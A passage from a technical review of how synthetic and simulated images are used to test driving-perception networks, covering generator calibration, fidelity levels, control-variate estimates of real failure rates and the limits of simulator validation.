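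Later work has not filled the gap. The acceptance test that Safaei and colleagues proposed in 2025 has no safety condition. In their 2026 paper, Safaei and colleagues add that safety-relevant outputs can agree when the evidence behind them has changed, and that even a longer list of objects would not reveal this change.

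## Tuning a generator towards one kind of fidelity

After measuring how often a network behaves differently on real and synthetic images, an engineer can try to reduce that rate by adjusting the generator, which is called calibration. The network stays fixed because it is what the engineer wants to test. The engineer has to decide which disagreement to reduce, because settings that bring the outputs closer may not bring the evidence or the safety verdicts any closer.

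### The objective

Cheng and colleagues allow for a commercial generator whose inner workings the engineer cannot see or change. They write the whole generator as two steps,

$$g_\theta(sd) = C_\theta(G(sd)),$$

where $G$ is the black box that turns the scenario description into an image, and $C_\theta$ is a transformation that the engineer adds after it. The transformation takes an image and returns one of the same size. It can be a brightness filter or a second neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable settings.

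The engineer also needs a calibration set $\mathcal{D}$ of matched pairs, each with a photograph $x$ and a synthetic image $G(sd)$. Definition 7 in the paper chooses the settings that minimise the total disagreement:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,\,G(sd)) \in \mathcal{D}} \text{loss}\Big(\text{sia}(\text{inter}(x, f, sd)),\ \text{sia}(\text{inter}(C_\theta(G(sd)), f, sd))\Big).$$

For each pair, the engineer runs the network on the photograph and on the transformed synthetic image, keeps only the information about the safety attributes from each output, and adds up the differences. To tune for output-level fidelity instead, the engineer compares the complete outputs.

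Cheng and colleagues offer two losses. The yes/no loss is 1 if the two reports differ in any way and 0 otherwise. The $L_1$ loss sums the absolute differences across attributes, $\sum_i |v_i - v_i'|$, which equals the number of disagreements when every attribute is 0 or 1.

Minimizing the two losses can lead to different settings. Suppose that with high contrast, the network's outputs differ on one car in each of 30 pairs, and with low contrast they differ on five cars in each of 10 pairs. The yes/no loss is 30 for high contrast and 10 for low contrast, so minimizing it leads to low contrast. The $L_1$ loss is 30 for high contrast and 50 for low contrast, so minimizing it leads to high contrast.

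With yes-or-no attributes, neither loss changes smoothly. If the engineer makes the images slightly brighter, the total stays the same until some car's confidence crosses the detection threshold, and then it jumps. Methods that follow a function's slope don't work when the function is flat almost everywhere, so the engineer has to try different settings, either on a grid or with a search method such as genetic programming.

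### A search over three filters

In their filter experiment, Cheng and colleagues set the contrast, brightness and sharpness filters each to 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2, where 1.0 leaves the image unchanged. They tried all $5^3 = 125$ combinations for each detector and each set of restyled images, and counted the mismatched objects, leaving out small boxes for the safety count.

The table shows the results for the images restyled to look like the simulator CARLA. Settings are in the order contrast, brightness, sharpness.

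| Detector | Best setting for safety | Safety disagreements, best to worst | Best setting for outputs | Output disagreements, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 105 to 123 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.8 | 112 to 131 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 215 to 244 | 0.9, 1.2, 0.9 | 462 to 516 |
| SSD300 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 105 to 130 | 0.9, 1.2, 0.8 | 117 to 141 |

For SSD300, darkening the images by 10% gave the fewest safety disagreements, while brightening them by 20% gave the fewest output disagreements. The same setting was best for both purposes in only three of the nine combinations of detector and synthetic dataset. On the same images, FCOS did best with 20% more contrast and SSD300 with 20% less.

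The benefit of the tuning is unclear because Cheng and colleagues compare the best setting with the worst, while an engineer would want to compare it with the unfiltered images. Those were among the 125 settings, but the paper does not report how many disagreements they produced. For SSD300, tuning could have removed anywhere from 0 to 25 disagreements compared with leaving the images unfiltered.

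They also used the same 90 pairs to choose the settings and to score them. The lowest of 125 counts will look good even if the filters make no difference. If all the settings were equally good, and their counts scattered independently around 117.5 with a standard deviation of just under 5, the lowest and highest would typically be about 105 and 130, which is the range they found for SSD300. This calculation exaggerates the role of chance, because neighbouring settings produce nearly the same image and therefore similar counts. But new pairs would be needed to measure how much of the range is due to the settings. Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that tuning improves the correlation between safety-critical errors on synthetic and real images is therefore premature.

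One sign of a real effect is that in eight of the nine combinations, the best setting for safety had a sharpness of 0.8, the lowest value on the grid. This would make sense if the generated images are crisper than camera images. All nine best settings had at least one filter at the edge of its range, so better settings may exist outside the grid.

### Adding the evidence to the objective

A single filter setting for every scene is crude, since a dark street and a sunny one may need different corrections. In their 2025 paper, Safaei and colleagues trained a small program, the calibrator, to choose settings for each scene. It uses the first synthetic image and the scenario description to predict how closely the image generator should follow its guide image and text prompt, which random seed to use, and how much to adjust contrast, brightness and blur. The photographs are needed only for training,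 so the calibrator can later be applied to scenes that nobody has photographed.

Let $x_i$ be the photograph in pair $i$ and $x_i^*$ the synthetic image drawn with the predicted settings. The calibrator learns to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big( \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}(x_i^*, x_i) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{OV}}(f(x_i^*), f(x_i)) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFF}}(x_i^*, x_i) \Big).$$

The terms measure the difference in appearance, the difference between the network's outputs, and the distance between the two evidence maps, which mark where a change would most affect the output. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much the last two terms count. The tested network is used only for measurement, and training never changes it.

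Safaei and colleagues trained the calibrator on their 1,701 calibration pairs and tested it on the 425 held-out pairs. The table gives the average change from the untuned images. A decrease in evidence distance is an improvement.

| Network | Appearance score | Output agreement | Evidence distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.208 | +0.178 | −0.064 |
| Drivable area | +0.187 | +0.208 | −0.025 |
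| Lane lines | +0.165 | +0.319 | −0.008 |

The gains in output agreement are large on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence results are weaker, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. For lane lines, the distance fell by 0.008, which is tiny compared with the threshold of 0.582 that 90% of the calibration pairs meet. For steering, the average fall of 0.064 is hard to reconcile with the threshold, because 90% of the calibration pairs have a distance of at most 0.064. A distance can't be negative, so a fall that large would mean that the tuning removed nearly all of it. The thresholds may come from images that were already tuned, or the held-out pairs may have started much further apart.

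The held-out pairs are probably also very similar to the training pairs. Safaei and colleagues describe the split as 80/20 by scene, but the five scenes have 447, 233, 270, 339 and 837 frames, and no combination of whole scenes adds up to 425, about 20% of the total. The training and held-out sets must therefore share frames from at least one drive. The test shows that the calibrator works on unseen frames, but it doesn't establish whether the calibrator would work on a new street.

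The gains also come from the whole loss, so isolating the evidence term's contribution would require a comparison with a calibrator tuned for outputs alone. For lane lines, Safaei and colleagues report that tuning for outputs alone lowered the evidence distance slightly more than the combined loss did.

### One pair with matching outputs and diverging evidence

Safaei and colleagues use a single pair to illustrate the danger of tuning for outputs alone. This tuning made the drivable-area network's two outputs more alike, cutting the output loss by 74%, but it increased the distance between the evidence behind them by 16%, from 0.541 to 0.630.

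The 74% drop in output loss is a small change in absolute terms, because the outputs already agreed almost perfectly before the tuning. The loss is 1 minus the IoU of the two predicted masks, and it fell from 0.0172 to 0.0044, so the IoU rose from 0.983 to 0.996. The combined loss reached the same IoU and also raised the evidence distance, but by only 7%. The example shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but one pair is not enough to tell how often this happens.

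For the same pair, tuning on the output loss alone should have reduced that loss, but it rose from 0.0006 to 0.3908. If the loss is the squared difference between the steering angles in radians, the steering error grew from 1.4° to 36°. Safaei and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to visual similarity, but they describe this variant as tuned only on the output loss, which has no term for visual similarity. The optimisation may have failed, or the calibrator may have improved most pairs at the expense of this one. With the combined loss, the steering error was about 3°, still worse than without tuning.

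### No gain in evidence with retrained generators

The gain in evidence agreement did not reappear in the 2026 study by Safaei and colleagues, who this time retrained the image generator instead of adjusting its settings. The baseline generator was trained only to reproduce its target images. Nine others had additional training goals. For each of the three networks, one generator was also trained to match outputs, one to match evidence maps and one to match evidence by class of object.

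On 96 pairs, none of the nine generators had a significantly lower evidence distance than the baseline. Safaei and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for multiple comparisons, because one of nine generators can easily look better by luck. For steering and lane lines, even the best of the nine was slightly worse than the baseline. For the drivable area, the best one improved on the baseline by 0.11 standard deviations of the difference between pairs.

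Tuning could still have a modest benefit. With 96 pairs, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.29 standard deviations, and the correction lowers that chance. Safaei and colleagues therefore report a null result with limited power and do not claim that the tuned generators are equivalent to the baseline.

They also point out that two things changed since the earlier paper, so the null result has no single explanation. They retrained all the weights of the generator's control network, which is a harder optimisation than predicting a few settings, and they evaluated the images on a smaller and stricter set of pairs. Testing the old calibrator on the new pairs would separate the effects of the two changes, but nobody has done this yet.

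The two papers differ in other ways that could matter. The appearance term compared the synthetic image with the photograph in the 2025 paper, but with the Virtual KITTI 2 rendering in the 2026 paper. The 2026 output and evidence terms still used the photograph, so the goals conflict if a network reacts differently to the rendering and the photograph. To save computation, the 2026 training also used a shortened search for the evidence, with a larger target change than in the evaluation. The generators therefore learned to match somewhat different maps from those used to evaluate them.

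The tuning did affect the networks' outputs. The table shows how well each network's outputs on the generated images agreed with its outputs on the photographs. Where there are three generators, it gives the range across them.

| Goal of the extra training | Steering agreement | Drivable-area agreement | Lane-line agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Steering | 0.25 to 0.28 | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
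| Drivable area | 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.44 to 0.49 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| Lane lines | 0.34 to 0.37 | 0.40 to 0.41 | 0.12 |

Tuning generators for the drivable area improved agreement for the drivable-area network by 0.06 to 0.11 but hardly changed it for the steering network. The steering row covers the three failed generators, including Generator 05. For the drivable area, tuning brought the outputs closer together without a detectable gain in the evidence.

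### Making simulator images look real

Most efforts to improve simulator images do not involve the tested network. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues includes 179 studies that try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and 41 of them generate or modify content. Fourteen use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Twelve use GANs, which train a generator to produce images that a second network, trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that a smaller visual discrepancy does not by itself show that the driving system behaves the same way.

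Some studies did check how translating the images affects the driving system's behaviour. In *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022), a GAN made CARLA's camera images more realistic, and the lane-keeping system then drove more like it did in reality. Stocco and colleagues also conclude that GAN translation narrows the gap between simulation and reality, and suggest translating the images while the simulated car is driving.

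The benefit of translation depends on the task and the measure. In Lambertenghi and Stocco's experiment, translation narrowed the gap in errors more reliably for steering than for vehicle detection, but did not improve the match in the networks' confidence for either task. A vehicle that slows down when its network's confidence is low could therefore still behave differently in simulation.

Newer diffusion models can change materials and shapes as well as colours. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) applies one, FLUX, to Virtual KITTI 2, then uses a program called REGEN to shift the images towards the look of a chosen real dataset. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes street photographs was more accurate on the enhanced images than on the original renderings, and most accurate when REGEN shifted them towards Cityscapes.

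Higher accuracy is a risky goal for a test, though. The scenes in Virtual KITTI 2 are copies of KITTI scenes, and a network trained on Cityscapes may struggle with KITTI's camera. If an engineer picks the enhancement that gives the highest accuracy, the images will become more like the network's training data, and the test may hide errors the network makes with KITTI's camera. The engineer should look for an enhancement that gives the same accuracy and the same errors as the matching KITTI photographs.

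Chen and Negrut (2024) use such a paired comparison in *Instance Performance Difference* to choose among image generators for lunar rock detection. They match each rock in a real picture with its synthetic counterpart and compare how well the detector does on the two. Choosing from a short list is the simplest form of calibration, and it leaves less room for overfitting than a search over 125 settings.

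*Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) reports a result that looks similar, but its diffusion translator runs in the vehicle. On real test tracks, the driving model often left its path with the translator off and completed several runs with it on. In a synthetic test, the translator is part of the simulator and the vehicle has to drive without it, so the result doesn't measure the same thing.

### How tuning can hide a real weakness

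A loss that counts all disagreements equally can favour a generator that hides failures. Suppose a network overlooks the near car in 50 of 1,000 photographs. With a bright filter, it finds the car in every synthetic image, giving 50 missed failures and no false alarms. With a dim filter, it overlooks the car in 30 of those 50 scenes and in 40 others, giving 20 missed failures and 40 false alarms. The loss is 50 for the bright filter and 60 for the dim one, so calibration selects the bright filter, whose images reveal none of the real failures.

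The engineer can correct this by giving missed failures more weight. If each missed failure counts five times, the loss is 250 for the bright filter and 140 for the dim one. Cheng and colleagues let the user choose the loss, so their definition allows such weights.

Assumptions about how the network ought to work can have the same effect. In the 2026 study, the researchers also penalised the generators tuned for evidence by class when that evidence lay in the sky, vegetation, buildings or terrain, which they considered undesirable. But if a steering network reacts to the sky in real driving, a faithful synthetic image has to trigger the same reaction. A generator that learns to suppress it would make the network look better than it is.

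### Overfitting to one network

A flexible calibrator can also produce agreement without repairing the image. Take the linear scorer from earlier, which adds up 150,528 pixel values with weights of +0.001 or −0.001. Suppose it misses the near car in the photograph but finds it in the synthetic image, with a score 0.3 above the threshold, because the generator draws the car too clearly. To make the scorer miss this car too, the calibrator only has to shift every pixel value by just over half a grey level against the sign of its weight:

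$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{0.51}{255} \approx 0.3.$$

The change is too small to see, and the car is still drawn too clearly. The same pattern typically shifts the score of a second scorer, whose weights have the same size but unrelated signs, by only 0.0008, so the original fault returns with that scorer.

Three filters that treat every part of the image the same way cannot produce such a pattern, but a generator with millions of weights might. None of the studies tested for it directly. An engineer can check by leaving a second network, as well as some of the pairs, out of the tuning. If the tuning has repaired the image, agreement should usually also improve for a second network that is sensitive to the same fault. The drivable-area generators in the 2026 study did not improve steering agreement, so their gain may be specific to one network.

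Tuning a generator to one network also makes it harder to compare versions of that network. Suppose a network fails in 60 synthetic scenes. Its developers retrain it, recalibrate the generator to the new version and count 40 failures. The drop may come from the network or from the generator. To find out, they have to run both versions on the same images, but then at least one version is tested on images not calibrated for it.

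*Physical AI* (2026) describes a related problem in robotics, where a simulator fitted to the behaviour of one control program can remain wrong in situations that program never enters. The paper recommends calibration data that also cover what later programs are likely to do. For a vision network, this would mean including pairs with the weather, viewpoints and road users that engineers plan to test, not only those in an existing dataset.

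Calibrating the simulated sensor avoids tuning to a network, so the calibration remains valid when developers retrain theirs. *VisionSIM* (2026) fits its model of a laser distance sensor to raw measurements from a physical device, so that the simulation reproduces the device's characteristic noise and failures. But matching the sensor corrects only the errors that come from the sensor. If the simulator draws car paint too smoothly, even a perfect camera model will record it that way, so the engineer still has to compare the network's outputs on matched pairs.

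## What a passed or failed synthetic test supports

An engineer runs the network on synthetic images and gets a pass or a failure for each scene. The conclusions the engineer can draw about the corresponding real scene depend on the kind of fidelity the images have, and a pass usually supports less than a failure does.

### Reading a verdict at each level

Each row of the table assumes that a synthetic image and its matched photograph meet the requirement in the first column. The next two columns show what the network's result on the synthetic image implies for the photograph.

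| Fidelity of the pair | Network fails on the synthetic image | Network passes | Valid for | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-level | Nothing follows from the pixel distance alone | Nothing follows | Any network | A robustness radius larger than the pixel distance |
| Feature-level | A hint that it fails on the photograph too | A hint that it passes | The tested network | A limit on how much later layers amplify differences |
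| Output-level | It fails on the photograph if its error is well above the limit | It passes if its error is well below the limit | The tested network | The same correct answer for both images |
| Decisive-feature, with matching outputs | As for output-level, and probably for the same reason | As for output-level, and probably for the same reason | The tested network | An explanation method that finds the right evidence |
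| Safety-level | It makes the same dangerous mistake on the photograph | It makes none of the listed dangerous mistakes | The tested network in one vehicle function | A complete list of dangerous mistakes |

"Well above" means by more than $\varepsilon_{out}$, the most by which the errors on the two images can differ. Suppose a steering network fails when it is off by more than 5°, and the tolerance is 4.1°, as Safaei and colleagues used in 2025. A synthetic error of 9.5° then means a real error of at least 5.4°, so the network also fails on the photograph. A synthetic error of 0.5° means a real error of at most 4.6°, so it also passes. For any synthetic error between 0.9° and 9.1°, the network could pass or fail on the photograph. That range probably covers most of the cases an engineer cares about, so a tolerance this wide makes output-level fidelity nearly useless for predicting verdicts.

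After a network is retrained, only input-level fidelity results still hold, and drawing a verdict from them requires a new robustness radius. Results at the other levels support stronger conclusions, but only about one network with fixed weights. Safaei and colleagues (2026) therefore limit every numerical claim to three frozen networks and call their method a diagnostic rather than a safety certificate.

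Renewing a lapsed result is easy in an offline test, because the engineer only has to run the new network on the same photographs and synthetic images. It takes much more work if the evidence came from driving a physical car. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that some of the old evidence may remain valid after an update. They propose comparing a partial recheck with a full one to see how much physical testing the partial one saves and which disagreements it misses.

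To establish any level of fidelity below the table's first row for a given pair, the engineer has to run the network on the photograph. That run already shows whether the network passes on the real image, so the synthetic image adds nothing for that scene. Synthetic tests are useful only where the engineer has not checked the level of fidelity but infers it from other pairs where the check succeeded. The rest of this section is about how far that inference can go.

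### What a one-sided definition leaves out

In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues set two aims: synthetic tests should reveal real safety problems, and the absence of problems in the tests "can provide a strong safety guarantee in real-world behavior". Their definitions are one-sided, as the paper notes, so they support only the first aim.

Let $S$ be the set of synthetic images that the engineer tested for the description $sd$. If every image in $S$ has safety-level fidelity, then

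$$\forall\, x^s \in S \;\; \exists\, \tilde{x} \in RW(sd): \quad f(x^s) \equiv_s f(\tilde{x}).$$

If the network overlooks the near car in one of these images, then there is a real image of a near car and a far car in the rain in which it also overlooks the near car. The engineer can therefore conclude that this failure can occur in reality.

Now suppose the network finds the near car in every image in $S$. For each of them there is a real image in which the network finds it too. That is compatible with the network overlooking the car in a thousand other real images, since the definition never mentions them. To rule them out, the engineer needs the condition in the other direction:

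$$\forall\, \tilde{x} \in RW(sd) \;\; \exists\, x^s \in S: \quad f(\tilde{x}) \equiv_s f(x^s).$$

With this condition, a network that fails on no image in $S$ also fails on no real image, because any failure on a real image would also occur on that image's counterpart in $S$.

The second condition is much harder to meet. $S$ has to be the set of images that were actually tested, because a counterpart that the generator could have drawn but didn't is no help. A generator that always draws the same image for a description meets the condition only if the network reaches the same safety verdict on every real image that fits that description. This is very unlikely for a description as broad as the braking scene.

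Nobody can check the condition on an infinite set of real images either, but an engineer can estimate how often it doesn't hold by collecting photographs on which the network fails and counting how many of those failures recur on the synthetic counterparts. If 300 randomly collected real failures all recur, the engineer can be 95% confident that the synthetic tests miss at most 1% of real failures, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Collecting 300 failures takes about 6,000 photographs if the network fails on 5% of them. Smaller samples give rougher estimates. In the two-generator example from the section on outputs, generator B missed five of the 50 real failures, or 10%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 22%.

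A failed synthetic test can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites E. Adams's study of large IBM software systems, in which over 60% of the faults caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing such faults hardly makes a system safer. A synthetic test may expose a genuine weakness that causes failures just as rarely, so the engineer also needs to know how common the scene is on real roads.

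### Vague descriptions make matches easy

A vague scenario description makes accidental matches likely. Suppose a network overlooks the near car in 2% of real rainy scenes, and the engineer has 200 photographs that fit the description. The chance that at least one of them shows a failure is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 98\%.$$

Almost any synthetic failure will therefore have a match among the photographs, even one caused by badly rendered rain. The engineer would then record the synthetic image as faithful, although it shares only the word "rain" and a missed car with the photograph.

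Adding the car's distance, its lane and the time of day to the description might leave five photographs. If the failure rate is still 2%, the chance of an accidental partner falls to about 10%, and a match becomes real evidence. But even when a failure is genuine, five photographs will rarely include one that shows the same mistake, so the engineer will reject many good images. That error is a cautious one, whereas a vague description leads the engineer to accept images because of accidental matches, and the definition doesn't limit how vague a description may be.

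A matched pair is the extreme case of a detailed description, because only one photograph fits and no others match by chance. With matched pairs, the engineer can also count missed failures and false alarms, and those counts support a different kind of conclusion.

### Estimating a real failure rate with imperfect images

Synthetic tests that often give the wrong result can still help estimate how often the network fails in reality, if the engineer also tests the network on some real scenes and uses the synthetic results as a correction. This is an old statistical technique called control variates.

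Let $F$ be 1 if the network fails on the photograph of a scene and 0 if it passes, and let $G$ be the same for the synthetic image. The engineer has $n$ matched pairs and $k$ further synthetic images without photographs. The estimate of the real failure rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{F}_n + \beta\,(\bar{G}_k - \bar{G}_n),$$

where $\bar{F}_n$ is the failure rate on the $n$ photographs, $\bar{G}_n$ the rate on their synthetic counterparts and $\bar{G}_k$ the rate on the further synthetic images. If the network fails more often on the further images than on the paired ones, the paired scenes were probably easier than usual, and the formula raises the estimate. A generator that makes every scene a little too hard raises both synthetic rates by the same amount, so its bias cancels.

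Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, work out the best weight $\beta$ when $\bar{G}_k$ is itself only an estimate. With that weight, the variance of the result is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)\text{Var}(F),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $F$ and $G$ over the pairs. Photographs alone would give $\text{Var}(F)/n$. If synthetic images are plentiful, $k/(k+n)$ is close to 1 and the variance falls by the factor $1 - \rho^2$.

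For the two generators with 1,000 pairs, this comes to:

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between real and synthetic failures | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Variance compared with photographs alone, best weight | 99.7% | 52% |
| Number of photographs that would be equally informative | 1,003 | 1,926 |
| Variance compared with photographs alone, weight 1 | 189% | 82% |

Generator A's images are worthless here, while generator B's almost double the value of the photographs.

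Suppose the engineer draws 20,000 more scenes with generator B and the network fails on 9% of them, compared with 8% of the paired ones. The best weight is about 0.53, so the estimate of the real failure rate rises from 5% to about 5.5%, and its standard error falls from 0.69 to 0.51 percentage points. Drawing another million scenes would reduce the standard error only to 0.50, because the remaining error comes from having only 1,000 photographs.

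The last row of the table shows a simpler version that always uses a weight of 1, so it adds the whole difference between the synthetic rates. It is also unbiased, but with generator A it nearly doubles the variance because it adds the generator's random verdicts to the estimate at full weight. An engineer who doesn't know how good the generator is should estimate the weight from the pairs.

These gains shrink when failures are rare. Suppose generator B still exposes 90% of real failures and raises false alarms on 3.7% of the scenes the network handles correctly, but the network now fails on only one real scene in 10,000. The false alarms outnumber the real failures by hundreds to one, the correlation falls to about 0.05, and the synthetic images are no more useful than generator A's. A generator for estimating rare failure rates needs an extremely low false alarm rate, the opposite of what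 one would want for finding failures.

The method also requires that both the paired and the further scenes come from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, in the same proportions. Zhao and colleagues write the overall failure rate as a weighted sum, $\theta = \sum_i \theta_i\, Op_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the failure rate in one type of scenario and $Op_i$ is the share of real driving of that type. If a network fails on 4% of rainy scenes and 0.5% of dry ones, and it rains during a tenth of the driving, the real rate is 0.85%. A test set that is half rain would give 2.25%. Luo and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their own method, because developers tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenes. They add that a correct average can hide poor performance in particular conditions.

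### Results from driving and robotics

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tried the method on real drives, using an internal simulator that reconstructs a recorded drive from its sensor data. They measured how close the vehicle came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the centre of its lane. For intersections they had 138 pairs of real and simulated drives and 781 further simulated drives, and for curvy roads 75 pairs and 423 further simulated drives. The correlations between real and simulated measurements were above 0.9, and the variance of the estimates fell by 70% to 83%. In the best case, adding simulation to the 138 real drives gave an estimate as precise as about 807 real drives alone would have given.

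These numbers are impressive, but they are for average distances, which are easier to reproduce than failures. In a reconstruction of a recorded drive, the other cars presumably follow their recorded paths, so a crowded intersection gives a small distance in both versions whatever the images look like. The result doesn't show that the driving system would make the same mistakes in the simulator.

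The paper's third experiment measured how well a four-legged robot followed speed commands, in 200 real trials with simulated counterparts and 400 further simulated ones. The correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, and the variance fell by only 0.3%. Training a small program on 50 of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. The paper equates the improvement to running 38% more real trials, but that doesn't count the 50 real trials used for training. With another split, which used 40 pairs for training, the variance fell from $2.048 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.926 \times 10^{-5}$, a reduction that about 6% more real trials would also have achieved.

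Training helped more when the researchers could use data from elsewhere. On nuPlan, a collection of driving scenarios, they used simulations in which the other cars ignore the tested one to estimate the results of simulations in which they react, which take more computation. For intersections, the plain method lowered the variance by up to 22%, and a trained predictor, which could also learn from other types of scenario, lowered it by up to 35%. Both sides of this comparison are simulated, so it provides no evidence about images.

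Prediction-powered inference, a newer relative of control variates, was designed for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robot arms:

1. Draw a large number of situations, such as objects and starting positions, from those the robot will face.
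2. Build a simulated copy of each and run the robot's control program in all of them.
3. Pick a few of the situations at random and run the real robot in those as well.
4. Average the differences between the real and simulated scores, and add this correction to the average simulated score.

This version uses a weight of 1. Its confidence interval assumes only that scores lie in a known range, so it is valid for any number of trials. The usual intervals assume a normal distribution, which a handful of trials may not follow. For two control programs, the researchers needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials. They also report a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help, and they offer a variant that combines the new interval with one from the real trials alone, which limits the loss if the simulator is poor.

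A saving of a quarter is small compared with the sixfold gain in the driving experiment, but it is probably closer to what an engineer should expect when each outcome is either success or failure and the simulator was built from models of the scene.

Papers on simulators often report a different correlation, which can't be used in the formula. *DreamFAR* (2026), a learned simulator for robot manipulation, has a correlation of 0.71 between real and simulated task progress. The researchers ran 32 episodes per condition in both the real world and the simulator, but computed the correlation over only six averages, one for each combination of control program and task. The correlation therefore describes whether the simulator ranks the six combinations correctly. With six points, its 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97. The simulator's scores also tended to be too high. That would matter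 little for a correction with paired trials, because a constant bias cancels, but the correlation from episode to episode would matter a great deal.

Engineers can't tell from an average failure rate which scenes to fix. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) applies control variates locally. For each candidate scenario, it estimates the failure measure in a small neighbourhood of similar scenarios, using a model fitted to the few real tests and corrected with many simulated ones. These estimates help determine which scenario to test next on the real system. This is closer to how engineers use synthetic tests in practice, which is to decide where to look for failures.

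### Certifying a simulator by its failure rate

One might instead try to show that a simulator's failure rate is close to the real one and then rely on the simulator alone. Zhao and colleagues define this as risk estimation fidelity. A simulator has it if the failure rates estimated from synthetic and real tests, $\hat{\theta}^s$ and $\hat{\theta}^r$, satisfy

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{\theta}^s - \hat{\theta}^r| < \epsilon\right) > 1 - \alpha.$$

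In an example with invented numbers, near misses count as failures, and the simulator passes if there is at least a 95% probability that its near-miss rate is within two percentage points of the rate on the road. The vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. The probability that the difference is within the tolerance is 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the probability to only 91%, so it still fails. The developers then improve the simulator, which narrowly passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

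That narrow interval describes the simulator's failure rate and not the vehicle's. The only direct evidence about the road is still 17 near misses in 500 scenarios, which is compatible with anything from about 1.8% to 5.0%. Zhao and colleagues split the difference between the two estimates into three parts to make this clear:

$$\hat{\theta}^s - \hat{\theta}^r = (\hat{\theta}^s - \theta^s) + (\theta^s - \theta^r) + (\theta^r - \hat{\theta}^r).$$

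Running more simulated tests reduces the first part, which is the sampling error in the simulation, and running more road tests reduces the last. Neither reduces the middle part, which is the simulator's bias.

The check is weakest for rare failures, which matter most for safety. If a vehicle fails in one scenario out of 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 road scenarios will include no failure. A simulator that never produces a failure would then agree perfectly with the road data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can pass the check because a small real sample happens to be inaccurate in the same way. They treat a failed check as good evidence that either the simulator or the sample is inaccurate, but think a passed check needs further support from the quality of the simulator's physical models and of its development. They leave combining these kinds of evidence in one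 calculation to future work.

They also note that equal failure rates can come from entirely different failures, as with generator A. Since missing a failure is the more dangerous error, a safety argument would only need confidence that the real failure rate is no higher than the simulated one. A deliberately pessimistic simulator could meet that requirement.

### Scenes with no real counterpart

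All of these methods need photographs or real drives of the kind of scene being tested. There are none for a tornado, so the engineer has to assume that what the matched pairs showed about the generator also holds for tornado scenes.

Even if it does, a pass or a failure means something different in rare scenes, which are usually harder. Say the network fails on 30% of them instead of the 5% in the two-generator example, while generator B still exposes the same share of real failures and raises false alarms at the same rate. Then 4.3% of the passed scenes are real failures, up from 0.5%, and 91% of the failed scenes are, up from 56%. So in rare scenes an engineer should trust failures more and passes less than the matched pairs suggest, even if image quality is unchanged.

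However, the images probably do get worse. A generator learns or encodes the appearance of rain and headlights from many examples, but the appearance of a tornado from very few. The simulated eye images described earlier show that agreement can collapse suddenly outside the tested conditions.

Lambertenghi and colleagues mention conformal prediction as a way to extend a guarantee to new cases. With 99 matched pairs, an engineer would sort the differences between the real and synthetic errors and take the 95th smallest. The difference for a new scene has a 95% probability of being no larger than this value. The guarantee holds for any network and any generator, but only if the new scene is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could just as well have been among them. A tornado scene is not exchangeable with 99 ordinary ones. The 95% is also an average over all scenes, so if 5% of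 scenes are rainy, the bound could hold in every dry scene and fail in every rainy one.

A practical check is to treat a known condition as unknown. The engineer estimates the miss rate and false alarm rate on dry daytime pairs, uses them to predict the agreement on night-time pairs, and compares the prediction with the actual result. Repeating this for several conditions would show how quickly the generator's reliability declines as scenes become less familiar. The check can't prove anything about tornadoes, but if the agreement found in daytime doesn't hold at night, there is no reason to trust the generator for tornadoes. Much of the evidence so far comes from KITTI pairs, which are of little use for this check because KITTI's raw recordings were all made in daytime.

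If a network fails a synthetic test on a kind of scene that nobody has photographed, that is a good reason to investigate. A pass supports a claim about real scenes of that kind only if there is also an argument for why the generator should be accurate there. Such an argument could be that the generator models how water scatters light and that measurements in other scenes confirmed this model.

### What 235 studies measured

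Researchers could have settled some of these questions by now if they routinely compared verdicts, but the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues suggests that few do. The reviewers searched the Scopus database in May 2026 for peer-reviewed work since 2018, found 4,195 publications and kept 235 that measure or reduce the gap between simulated and real tests of driving systems.

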